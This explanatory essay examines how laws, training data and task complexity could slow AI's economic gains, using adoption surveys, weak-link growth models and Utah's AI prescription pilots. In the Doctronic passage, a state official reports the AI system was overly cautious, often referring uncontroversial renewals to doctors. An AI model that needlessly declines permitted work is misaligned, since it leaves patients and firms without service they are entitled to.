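# How regulation, training data and task complexity could slow the economic impact of transformative AI

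## The gap between what AI can do and what the economy gains from it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Even a capable model adds to output only once people use it in real work, and in late 2026 AI systems can do many things that most businesses do not yet use them for. Economists and AI researchers disagree about why this gap exists and how long it will last. Some expect more capable systems to close it within a few years, while others expect it to take decades because earlier technologies such as electricity took that long to change how factories worked.

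Three of the proposed reasons for this gap are laws that limit or delay use, shortages of good data, and the complexity of real work. Each is a possible brake, which here means anything that delays or reduces the economic effect of what AI can already do. A brake is not necessarily bad. For example, a law that keeps an unsafe system out of hospitals may be well worth having.

Deployment means putting an AI system to regular use in real work, as opposed to testing it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology across firms, jobs and countries. A hospital that uses a note-taking system on every ward has deployed it, even if no other hospital has, but a month's trial would not count as deployment. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between capability, deployment and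 the transformation of society. They attribute part of the disagreement over AI forecasts to people having different stages in mind.

Economists usually measure the gain from a technology by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Labour here means hours of work, and capital means machines, buildings and software. A country can produce more by working longer or by buying more machines. TFP rises only when the same hours and the same machines yield more, so economists calculate its growth as a remainder:

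TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × growth in hours) − (capital's share of income × growth in capital)

Suppose output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and capital by 2%, and workers receive two-thirds of all income. The extra hours and capital then account for about 1.3 points of the growth, and total factor productivity for the other 1.7. Separating the two matters for AI because a data-centre boom raises output through investment alone, whether or not the computers make anyone more productive.

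### From a capable model to higher output

Suppose a model can read a car damage claim, compare it with the policy and draft a decision. An insurer first needs permission to use it. If the law requires a licensed person to decide each claim, the model can only advise. The insurer then needs data to fit the model to the job: its policy wordings, its past decisions and the unwritten habits of its best claims handlers. The system also has to complete the whole job, which includes telephoning the driver, inspecting the car and arguing with the garage. If a person still does all of that, the claim closes hardly any sooner. Finally, the insurer has to reorganise, because drafting a decision in two minutes saves little time if a manager approves the drafts in a weekly batch.

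The effects of these steps multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the law allows AI in 80% of the work, the insurer has usable data for 70% of that part, the AI can finish half of what remains, and the firm reorganises around half of what the AI finishes. The firm then reorganises around AI in only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 14%, of the work, even though the model can draft nearly every decision. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about which of these fractions a better model would raise. Optimists think it would raise most of them, since a more capable system needs fewer examples, finishes more of the job and can help to redesign the office. Sceptics answer that a better model does not by itself change a licensing law or a manager's habits.

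*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the European association of chambers of commerce, found a positive link between AI adoption and labour productivity, strongest for image recognition and process automation. The study used a fixed-effects regression, which removes differences that stay constant over time, such as one country always being richer than another. This method cannot establish whether AI adoption caused the higher productivity. Firms that are already becoming more productive may have more money and staff to spare for AI.

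### Use in late 2026

Sarma and colleagues cite a measure of AI capability from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human. In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI have released several newer models since.

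The RAND report is an example of such work. Language models wrote most of its text in late 2025, while the researchers set the direction, checked the facts and ordered revisions. They found unsupported claims and citations to papers that did not exist, but still concluded that the method had let a small team cover more material in less time. In September 2026 OpenAI went further and introduced agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, which it said can take on ongoing responsibilities.

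Ordinary people have taken up AI quickly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) summarises a June 2025 Census Bureau survey in which more than half of US adults said someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. In the European Union, 32.7% of people had used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in the previous three months, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, ranging from 64% of those aged 16 to 24 to 7% of those aged 65 to 74.

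Businesses report less AI use. The main American source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks a sample of employers every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts use at 18% of firms between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The latest figure, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, is 25.0% of firms, according to Census data republished in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by Kent Applied, a consultancy.

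Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) puts the share of EU businesses using AI at 20% in 2025. It was 7.7% in 2021. Use varies widely by country, with 42% in Denmark but 5.2% in Romania, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. It also varies by industry. More than 60% of information and communication firms use AI, compared with generally under 12% in construction, transport and hospitality, data.europa.eu reports. The 2025 average is quickly becoming out of date. In Finland, 55% of enterprises used AI in spring 2026, up 17 percentage points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Finland already had one of the highest rates in Europe, so its figure is a poor guide to the EU as a whole, but it shows how quickly a country's rate can change.

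### Why the measures differ so much

Around the end of 2025, four defensible estimates of how much of America uses AI at work ranged from 18% to 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares several of them.

| What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
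| The same, counting each firm by its workforce | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% | Allen |
| Workforce at firms whose executives report AI use | 78% | Allen |

Estimates of AI adoption differ partly because some count firms and others count workers. Suppose a town has nine shops with ten workers each and one factory with 210, and the only people who use AI are 60 of the factory's workers. Then 10% of firms use AI, 70% of workers are at a firm that uses it, and 20% of workers use it themselves. American employment is even more concentrated in large firms. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers, by Allen's figures, and these large firms use AI most.

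Allen thinks such differences in what each survey counts are the biggest cause of the spread, but they cannot be the main cause of the widest gap in the table. Counting by workforce raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which is still 46 points below the 78% that executives report on the same kind of count. The choice of firms in each sample may explain some of the remaining gap, but the question asked and the person answering probably matter a great deal. Allen suggests that Census respondents may take the question to mean substantial use, and that senior executives may feel some pressure to say that their firm has adopted AI. About one in ten Census respondents answered "do not know".

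The wording of a survey question can nearly double the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* explains that this phrasing left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. On 17 November 2025, the Bureau began asking about use in any business function. A bakery whose owner used a chatbot to write advertisements could honestly have answered no in October and yes in December. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 under the old question, then jumped to about 18% under the new one. Among the five big industries that Allen compared, manufacturing had the largest proportional jump, 159%, though manufacturers had hardly changed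 what they were doing in so short a time.

A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a surge that never took place, and the real pace can be measured only from readings under the same wording. Under the 2025 wording, use rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, or about 0.7 points a month. If that pace continued, half of American firms would be using AI by about the end of 2029. The Bureau then changed the question again. The programmer Willison (2026) recounts in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order led it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term used to be AI. The first two readings after the switch were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have confused few people.

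American and European figures are not directly comparable either. Eurostat counts only businesses with ten or more employees, while the Census Bureau includes the smallest employers, and 57% of American firms have fewer than five workers. European figures also depend on the question asked. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports on a survey for the European Commission in which 42% of small and mid-sized companies said they used AI or "algorithmic management", a term that also covers scheduling and monitoring software without AI. Most of these companies called their use limited and experimental.

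### Use without much gain

Even the highest of these figures measures how widely AI is used, which is weak evidence of how much work it does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that among American firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% use it only to assist people with their tasks. Allen reports that 41% of workers use generative AI for work, but only 12% used it daily in the week before the survey.

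Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In 69% of the firms, someone was actively using AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled what they got done in that time, they would gain an hour and a half of extra work in a forty-hour week, or less than 4%. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, though they expected a modest gain over the next three. The period they reported on began in early 2023, when few firms used AI and the models were much weaker, so their reports are better evidence of a slow start than of what the models of late 2026 can do for a firm that uses them heavily.

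The Census Bureau's question about jobs gave a similar result. Tabarrok notes that in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of responding businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and cuts. A firm can become more productive without changing its headcount, so this is weaker evidence about output than the executives' answers. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had already taken over large parts of many jobs.

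### Three brakes, delays and ceilings

Regulation can limit the use of AI by reserving tasks for licensed people, requiring approval before use, or placing duties on developers and users. Shortages of data make a model unreliable at a task, because it has learned from too few good examples or from none that resemble the firm's own cases. Complexity makes it harder for AI to finish a job and for firms to reorganise around AI, since real jobs are long, have unclear goals and contain parts that depend on one another.

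Energy, capital, workforce skills and customers' preference for humans can also slow AI's economic impact. They come up below only where they strengthen or weaken the effects of regulation, training data or task complexity.

An obstacle to AI's economic impact can delay the gain or limit its size. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and AI could raise that to 120. With a ten-year delay, the economy loses 20 units a year, or 200 in total, and then gets the full gain. If output instead rises at once, but only to 105, the economy loses 15 units a year for as long as the limit lasts. The total loss from the limit is smaller at first, but it exceeds the loss from the delay in the fourteenth year and keeps growing.

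The same obstacle can be a delay or a ceiling, depending on what happens later. A three-year safety review is a delay if regulators finish it, but comes close to a ceiling if every new version of the system has to start again. A law that reserves a job for humans is a ceiling while it remains in force, but only a delay if a legislature eventually repeals it. Missing data may cause only a delay if someone can collect them, but some of the knowledge AI needs may never be recorded.

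A delay and a ceiling look alike in any single year, because either could explain a low figure for use. Over time, use and output keep climbing under a delay but level off under a ceiling, even as the models improve. The steady rise in the Census figures is evidence against a low ceiling on adoption, but there could still be a ceiling on the gain itself. Even if every firm used AI, output could rise only a little if the tasks that AI speeds up are not the ones that limit production.

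## Why a few unautomated tasks can limit the whole gain

Suppose an insurance office handles one claim at a time, and each claim passes through ten stages, each of which takes a different worker an hour. The office buys an AI system that does nine of the stages almost instantly. A claim now takes one hour instead of ten, so the office settles ten times as many. Making the AI a thousand times faster would add almost nothing, because the last stage still takes a person an hour. The office can gain more only by speeding up that stage, for instance by moving the nine freed workers to it. If all ten can share the work without getting in each other's way, a claim takes six minutes, and the office settles a hundred times as many claims as at first.

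The last stage is a weak link, an essential task that improves slowly and so limits the output of everything that depends on it. Economists apply the same arithmetic to whole economies. There, the size of the gain depends on how many tasks people must still do, whether workers freed by automation can move to those tasks, and how well doing more of one task can make up for doing less of another.

### The task model

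The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones, and very high for two brands of petrol. If one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, buyers increase their relative use of it by about σ times 10%. When σ is below 1, they therefore spend a smaller share of their money on whatever gets cheaper. Every task is also essential in this case, because no amount of the others makes up for having none of it.

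Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a standard formula that combines all the tasks in an economy:

output = A × (average of I^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here A is general productivity, and I is the amount of input, such as labour and machinery, that goes into a task. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so a task with a huge input adds almost nothing to the average, and the tasks with the smallest inputs largely determine the result. In the insurance office, σ is 0.5 and ρ is −1, so I^ρ is 1/I, which is the time a stage takes. The formula then adds up the times.

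### How large the gain can be

Let f be the unautomated share, the fraction of tasks that people must still do, and let every task start with one unit of input. AI makes all the other tasks nearly free, so their inputs become enormous and they drop out of the average. Suppose the freed workers and capital then spread evenly over the remaining tasks. Each of these now has 1/f units of input, and the average becomes f × (1/f)^ρ, which equals f^(1−ρ). Raising that to the power 1/ρ gives the factor by which output rises:

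gain if inputs move = f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, where the exponent is −2 and output rises 100-fold. They present this as a fairly pessimistic case, since people still do a tenth of all tasks and those tasks limit the gain from automating the rest.

But the result assumes that everyone can move. A former claims handler would have to be as useful in a nursing home or on a roof as the people already working there. If nobody can move, the remaining tasks keep their one unit of input, the average is simply f, and the factor is smaller:

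gain if inputs stay = f^(1/ρ)

Erdil and Besiroglu do not report this second case, which is calculated from the same model. In it, their 100-fold gain falls to tenfold.

| Unautomated share | Freed inputs | Gain at ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | Gain at ρ = −2 (σ = 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.1 | Move | 100-fold | 32-fold |
| f = 0.1 | Stay | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| f = 0.3 | Move | 11-fold | 6.1-fold |
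| f = 0.3 | Stay | 3.3-fold | 1.8-fold |

If workers can move freely between tasks, the gain is multiplied by 1/f whatever the value of ρ. With f = 0.1, the gain is then 32-fold at ρ = −2 and never drops below tenfold, however negative ρ becomes. Erdil and Besiroglu's suggestion that values of ρ below about −2 would block massive increases in output is therefore too pessimistic in this case. If workers can't move, the gain shrinks towards nothing as ρ becomes more negative.

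Even if only one in ten of the freed inputs can move, output rises 19-fold with f = 0.1 and ρ = −1. The gain also depends on where they move. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) finds in a related model that productivity is especially sensitive to thinly staffed tasks, so adding a few people to those tasks could raise output more than adding many elsewhere.

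### Unlimited software

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones gives an example of a weak link at the scale of a country. Software is about 2% of American GDP, and he calculates that unlimited free software would make the country just 2% richer. People would still need the same houses, meals and hospital beds, which free software would not provide.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) make this calculation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Counting tasks is difficult, so they use s, the share of GDP that goes to the tasks AI takes over. If those tasks become free and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). This is the formula for inputs that don't move between tasks, with 1−s in place of f.

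Jones gives the rule that unlimited amounts of something raise GDP by that thing's share of GDP, but this is roughly true only when σ is 0.5. Unlimited software adds about 2% to GDP in that case, about 6% if σ is 0.75, and less than 1% if σ is 0.3. If the programmers and their computers could be equally useful in other work, the 2% gain would become about 4%. The gain is small under all these assumptions because the other 98% of the economy is still as scarce as before.

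The example covers only doing today's software tasks for free. It leaves out new software that takes over other work, such as accounting or driving lorries, and most of the hoped-for gain from AI would come from such software. Jones and Tonetti therefore also consider AI that does half of all paid work, or about a third of GDP, at no cost. With σ at 0.3, output still rises by less than a fifth. It rises by half if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if σ is 0.75, so the conclusion here depends heavily on the elasticity.

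### Evidence on the elasticity

Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly, but economists have spent decades estimating how easily capital replaces labour. Two papers review that work. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run US value between 0.45 and 0.87. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9, which fell to 0.3 after correcting for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print some results more readily than others) and two problems of method. Both reviews reject a value of 1, the point at which weak links disappear from the model.

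Erdil and Besiroglu rely on the higher range, which includes their σ of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They argue that the published estimates for capital and labour are an upper limit on σ between tasks, because those estimates include two responses to high wages. A firm can shift its spending between tasks, which σ measures, or it can hand a task from a worker to a machine. This is a good reason to prefer a value towards the low end, though it does not establish 0.3 in particular.

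The history of computers also points to a σ below 1. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing power became vastly cheaper and more plentiful. If firms could easily substitute computing for other inputs, they should have spent a growing share of their money on it. Instead the share fell, even though computers spread to new tasks over those years, which by itself would have raised it. But the computers of 2000 to 2025 could do far fewer kinds of work than current AI, so their history is a weaker guide to the effects of a system that can replace a whole worker.

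With f = 0.1 and free movement of workers, lowering the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the gain from 100-fold to 27-fold. If the elasticity is 0.3 and workers cannot move, output rises only 2.7-fold. Movement therefore matters more than the elasticity in this case, although economists have written far more about the elasticity.

### From the size of the gain to its speed

Explosive growth means world output growing by 30% a year or more, about ten times the usual rate. At 30% a year, output takes about 17.5 years to rise 100-fold. The same rise spread over 50 years averages 9.6% a year, and over a century 4.7%. A long enough delay can therefore rule out explosive growth without lowering the final level of output, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that such delays are possible.

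However, a delay prevents explosive growth only if it spreads the gain out over time. A 20-year ban followed by rapid automation would just postpone the explosion.

Most of the gain also arrives late, which an average growth rate doesn't show. With ρ = −1 and free movement, automating the first half of all tasks raises output to 4 times its original level, and automating the next 40% raises it to 100 times. If AI takes over 3% of the original tasks each year for 30 years, until a tenth are left, growth averages about 17% a year, but it starts at 6% and exceeds 30% in each of the last four years. The same automation would have to be spread evenly over about 65 years to keep growth below 30% in every year. Slow early growth is therefore poor evidence against a later boom, because the model predicts it whether or not a boom follows.

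If some tasks always need people, growth eventually slows again. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people seem likely to do some work for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or running a kindergarten class. They show that once everything else is nearly free, output can grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks. Without that slow improvement, the level of output would reach a ceiling.

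### Where law, complexity and data enter

A law that reserves a task for people raises f, the share of tasks not automated, even if AI could do the task perfectly. Erdil and Besiroglu call a ban on unsupervised AI in courtrooms or hospitals an "artificial bottleneck". Task complexity also raises f, because people must still do whatever AI cannot finish. At ρ = −1, doubling f cuts the gain to a quarter of its previous size if inputs can move between tasks, and to half if they cannot.

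Licensing can also stop workers whose tasks are automated from moving into the tasks that remain. Suppose AI could do 90% of tasks, but the law reserves 20% of all tasks for people on top of the 10% AI cannot do. The share of tasks left to people, f, then rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and with ρ = −1 the gain falls from 100-fold to 11-fold. If all the tasks left to people also require licences that the displaced workers cannot get, the gain falls to 3.3-fold.

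Any such rule reduces the gain by more as AI improves. A law that reserves a further 5% of tasks for people would lower the gain from fourfold to 3.3-fold if people would otherwise do half of all tasks, but from 400-fold to 100-fold if they would otherwise do only 5%. A rule that hardly anyone notices in 2026 could later become one of the main limits on output, which would also give people a much stronger reason to repeal it.

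Poor data can delay the automation of a task, or a firm may automate it anyway and get bad results. If half of an AI's drafts are useless, the firm gets half as much usable work as the number of drafts suggests, and checking them all is itself a task for people. In the formula, poor quality keeps the input to an automated task modest instead of enormous.

### Where the model is weakest

The largest estimated gains depend on the false assumption that automated tasks become free. At σ = 0.87, the top of Knoblach and colleagues' range, the formula for free movement gives a gain of nearly 50 million-fold when f = 0.1. No economy could supply the computers, energy and materials for that. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the assumption makes the results look more impressive than they should when ρ is close to zero. The assumption also matters at ρ = −1, where the 100-fold gain falls to tenfold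 if AI does ten times as much of each automated task as people used to do. Even a 50-fold gain would require AI to do 90 times as much.

The cost of setting up AI for each task also leaves some work to people. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) models the fixed cost of training or adapting a system before it is useful. A large factory can spread that cost over millions of inspections, but a person may be cheaper for a small workshop with the same task. So f depends on prices and firm size as well as on what AI can do.

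Erdil and Besiroglu admit they have no good information about f. One difficulty is that tasks have no natural size, so the same job can be listed as ten tasks or a hundred. Jones and Tonetti asked an AI research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge when machines had taken them over. By that measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If this is roughly right, machines have already taken over most of the tasks of 1950 without any lasting rise in the growth rate. But the estimate rests on a language model's judgement, and Jones and Tonetti's results change a good deal when they halve the rate of automation.

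The list of tasks also changes over time. Nobody repaired computers in 1900, for example. But Jones and Tonetti keep the list fixed and treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, such as using a tractor to till the soil. They acknowledge that a model with new kinds of goods would be worth exploring.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that their model spreads innovation evenly across all tasks, although firms have the strongest reason to improve the tasks that most limit output. If nursing becomes the main limit, whoever invents a good nursing robot will make a fortune. Coey adds that AI may help people with tasks it cannot do alone, which would raise output even if f stayed the same. Coey has not built these two effects into a model, so their size is unknown. They apply more readily to task complexity and poor data than to regulation, since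 inventing a better robot does not give a hospital legal permission to use it.

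## Laws that reserve work for people or require approval first

Most of the laws that keep people involved in work predate modern AI, and few mention it. Some require a person to do the work, supervise it or sign off on it. Others forbid the sale of a product, such as a drug, until a regulator approves it. Liability law does neither, but the risk of a lawsuit can lead a firm to keep a person in charge.

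### Five ways the law requires a person

*Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) sorts the rules that require people by whether they specify who may act, who must be present, who decides, who controls the machine, or who bears responsibility.

An occupational licence is government permission to do a defined kind of work. An AI system cannot hold one, however well it does the work. North Carolina requires a licence for surveying. Rinehart describes how a federal court let the state apply that rule to drone operators who sold maps and models. The case was not about AI, but it shows that a licensing requirement can cover a product that machines now largely make.

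Staffing rules specify who must be present. American freight trains must carry two crew members, while some European countries now run them with one. In August 2026 a divided federal appeals court upheld the American rule, finding that the railroad regulator had reasonably justified it on safety grounds, according to Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*. Cutting the crew from two to one would at most double the number of trains the same staff could run. The rule becomes much more costly once a train can run safely with nobody on board.

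In other work, the law lets software make recommendations but requires a person to decide. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI on claims, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Insurers can still automate approvals.

American rules still require two pilots on a commercial airliner, even though pilots spend much of a flight supervising automatic systems. The rules determine who controls the aircraft, and they keep pilots employed largely for the rare occasions when the automation fails.

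Laws can also hold particular people responsible for work. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to personally certify its financial reports. Even if AI prepared the whole report, both officers would still have to sign it. They could go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one, so they have a strong reason to check the report before signing.

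Many of these rules exist for a good reason: customers often cannot judge an expert's work, and a licence gives them some assurance that the expert has had training. The economics blog Conversable Economist accepts this case for doctors and nurses, but warns that licensing also helps people already in a job to keep competitors out. Someone who defends a rule on safety grounds may therefore be right about the danger and still profit from the rule. Economists call an alliance between people who support a rule on principle and people who profit from it "Baptists and bootleggers", because American preachers and illegal sellers of alcohol both supported legal limits on drink.

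In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth describes a Tennessee programmer who sold schools and hospitals a system that recognised the faces of people who should not be on the premises. The state's board for alarm installers thought this was similar enough to installing alarms to require a licence. Getting one would have taken months, and meanwhile competitors caught up. Tennessee has since stopped licensing alarm installers.

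### Prescriptions, therapy, insurance and legal advice

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe medicine, as Perrone explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah is testing an exception. Its "regulatory sandbox" lets officials waive state rules for a company that wants to test a product. An AI service called Doctronic went live in Utah in December 2025 under a 12-month agreement, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. It renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines and charges $4 for each renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that the state made exceptions to several laws, including those on licensing, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing.

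The exemption reduces human review in stages. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after it has gone. The system then works alone and refers a request to a doctor only when its own rules require it. Deseret News (2026) reports nine groups, so the first stage alone covers 2,250 requests. From January to September 2026, Doctronic received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them.

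That is very few for a state of about 3.5 million people, and the licensing law can't be the whole explanation, because Utah had waived it. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, told Perrone that the system had been overly cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Many patients may also not know about the service or prefer their own doctor.

Doctors object that a renewal is also a chance to notice what has changed in a patient's health. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused a March 2026 request from 11 members of its medical licensing board to halt the pilot. The board's head, Alan Smith, notes that the list of eligible drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. Doctronic says that its results agree with human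 doctors 97% of the time and that no patient has come to harm. But volunteer clinicians reviewing renewals for the state flagged 13 over safety concerns, and both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI in each case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that about three months into the pilot, the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

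Utah has nevertheless gone further by allowing a company called Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions by AI, for acne creams and similar treatments, in a pilot that runs until 5 October 2027. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions daily after they are issued for the next 500, and then reviews a weekly sample. Another company, Legion Health, has permission to renew some psychiatric medicines, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

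But a state can waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke asks in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the acne app is a medical device that needs permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA told Perrone that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, though it has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services outright.

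Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, bars AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. Rinehart counts seven states that passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in decisions about insurance coverage or reimbursement.

People already get legal help from AI without any change in the law. Drafting a contract for someone else has long required a law licence, but when a chatbot drafts one, Allensworth notes, it is hard to say whether the user or the company behind the chatbot has practised law without a licence. People have sued to stop this, but Allensworth expects that much of the work that now counts as legal practice will no longer need a licence. The licence requirement is firmer in court. People may generally represent themselves,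 using help they got from a chatbot at home, but only a human lawyer can file a motion for someone else.

### Approval before use

A rule that requires approval before sale can delay a product even if the law doesn't require a person to be involved in the work afterwards. Driverless cars and software that reads medical images face such rules, but drugs are the clearest example of how they cause delay.

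A new drug first goes through laboratory and animal tests. It then usually goes through three phases of trials in people, starting with a few dozen volunteers to find a safe dose and ending with hundreds or thousands of patients, some of whom take a placebo or an existing treatment for comparison. The regulator then reviews the results. AI can shorten the search for a promising molecule and help plan the trials, find suitable patients, analyse the data and write the application.

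AI can't shorten the time patients have to take a drug in a trial. Testing whether a pill prevents heart attacks over three years takes three years, plus the months needed to enrol everyone. A regulator could accept an earlier sign instead, such as better cholesterol readings, but some drugs have improved those readings without helping patients.

Suppose, with invented figures, that discovery and laboratory work take four years, trials six and the regulator's review one. If AI cut the first four years to one and saved another year on enrolment and paperwork, the total would fall from 11 years to 7. Patients would benefit greatly, but the whole process would be only about 1.6 times as fast, compared with four times for the laboratory stage. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) makes a similar estimate for aviation, where new aircraft need prototypes, thousands of hours of physical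 tests and regulators' approval. If AI can speed up perhaps 30% of that process, even AI that completed its part instantly would make the whole only about 1.4 times as fast.

Approval requirements could limit the number of new drugs as well as delay each one. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen supposes that AI raises the rate of good drug ideas tenfold, and argues that the FDA's rate of approval then becomes the limit. Shortages of money, patients and reviewers would limit approvals before the length of trials did, since a hundred trials can run at once. In his 2023 essay *Heretical thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado cites a rise in trial costs from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. At $500,000 each, a trial with 1,000 patients costs $500 million, and the industry could hardly pay for ten times as many trials. Dourado blames most of the increase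 on dysfunction in the industry, so changing the law might not bring costs down.

AI could still produce more new drugs from the same number of trials by choosing better candidates. If better selection raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in ten to three in ten, the number of new drugs would triple without any change in the rules. The gain would take years to appear, because the better candidates would still have to go through trials.

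Regulators demand evidence in advance because some harms are irreversible and hard to trace. Around 1960, doctors in Europe gave thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, and thousands of babies were born with malformed limbs. The United States largely avoided this harm because an FDA reviewer kept asking the manufacturer for more data.

### Signatures that no law demands

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient knows who is responsible, the doctor can lose their licence, and the doctor's insurer can pay compensation. Nonalgorithmic notes that automated renewal spreads responsibility across the developer, the doctor who reviewed an earlier batch, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, says courts have not worked out who pays for such errors, mostly because they have not yet been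 asked to decide.

A firm that faces this uncertainty may choose to keep a human reviewer. Suppose a review costs $5 per case, and the AI makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 cases, causing $10,000 in damages on average. The mistakes then cost an average of $10 per case. A reviewer who catches 60% of them saves $6 per case, which is more than the review costs. If a better model makes only one such mistake in 10,000 cases, the reviewer saves only 60 cents per case, and the firm has good reason to drop the review.

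Liability should therefore hold AI back less as AI improves, whereas a law that requires a person's signature applies even to a perfect system. But a firm can weigh likely damages against the cost of a human reviewer only if it knows its error rate and can estimate what a court would award. A firm that fears a single ruinous verdict may keep the reviewer long after the cost stops being justified in the average case.

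Some firms try to limit their liability by contract instead. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but its user terms cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration. These terms make it cheaper for the company to remove the doctor and leave patients with more of the risk. In Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Mello lists accountability for errors among the pilot's open problems.

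### The arithmetic of a required sign-off

Suppose a professional spends 60 minutes on each case, and AI learns to do all of that work in seconds, but the law still requires the professional to review each case for 6 minutes. One person can then finish ten cases an hour instead of one. If the review takes 20 minutes, the limit is three an hour. A better model cannot raise either figure, because the AI's work already takes almost no time.

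| What the professional still does | Average time per case | Largest gain in output per professional |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews every case for 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 3-fold |
| Reviews every case for 6 minutes and redoes one in ten | 12 minutes | 5-fold |
| Reviews every case for 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 10-fold |
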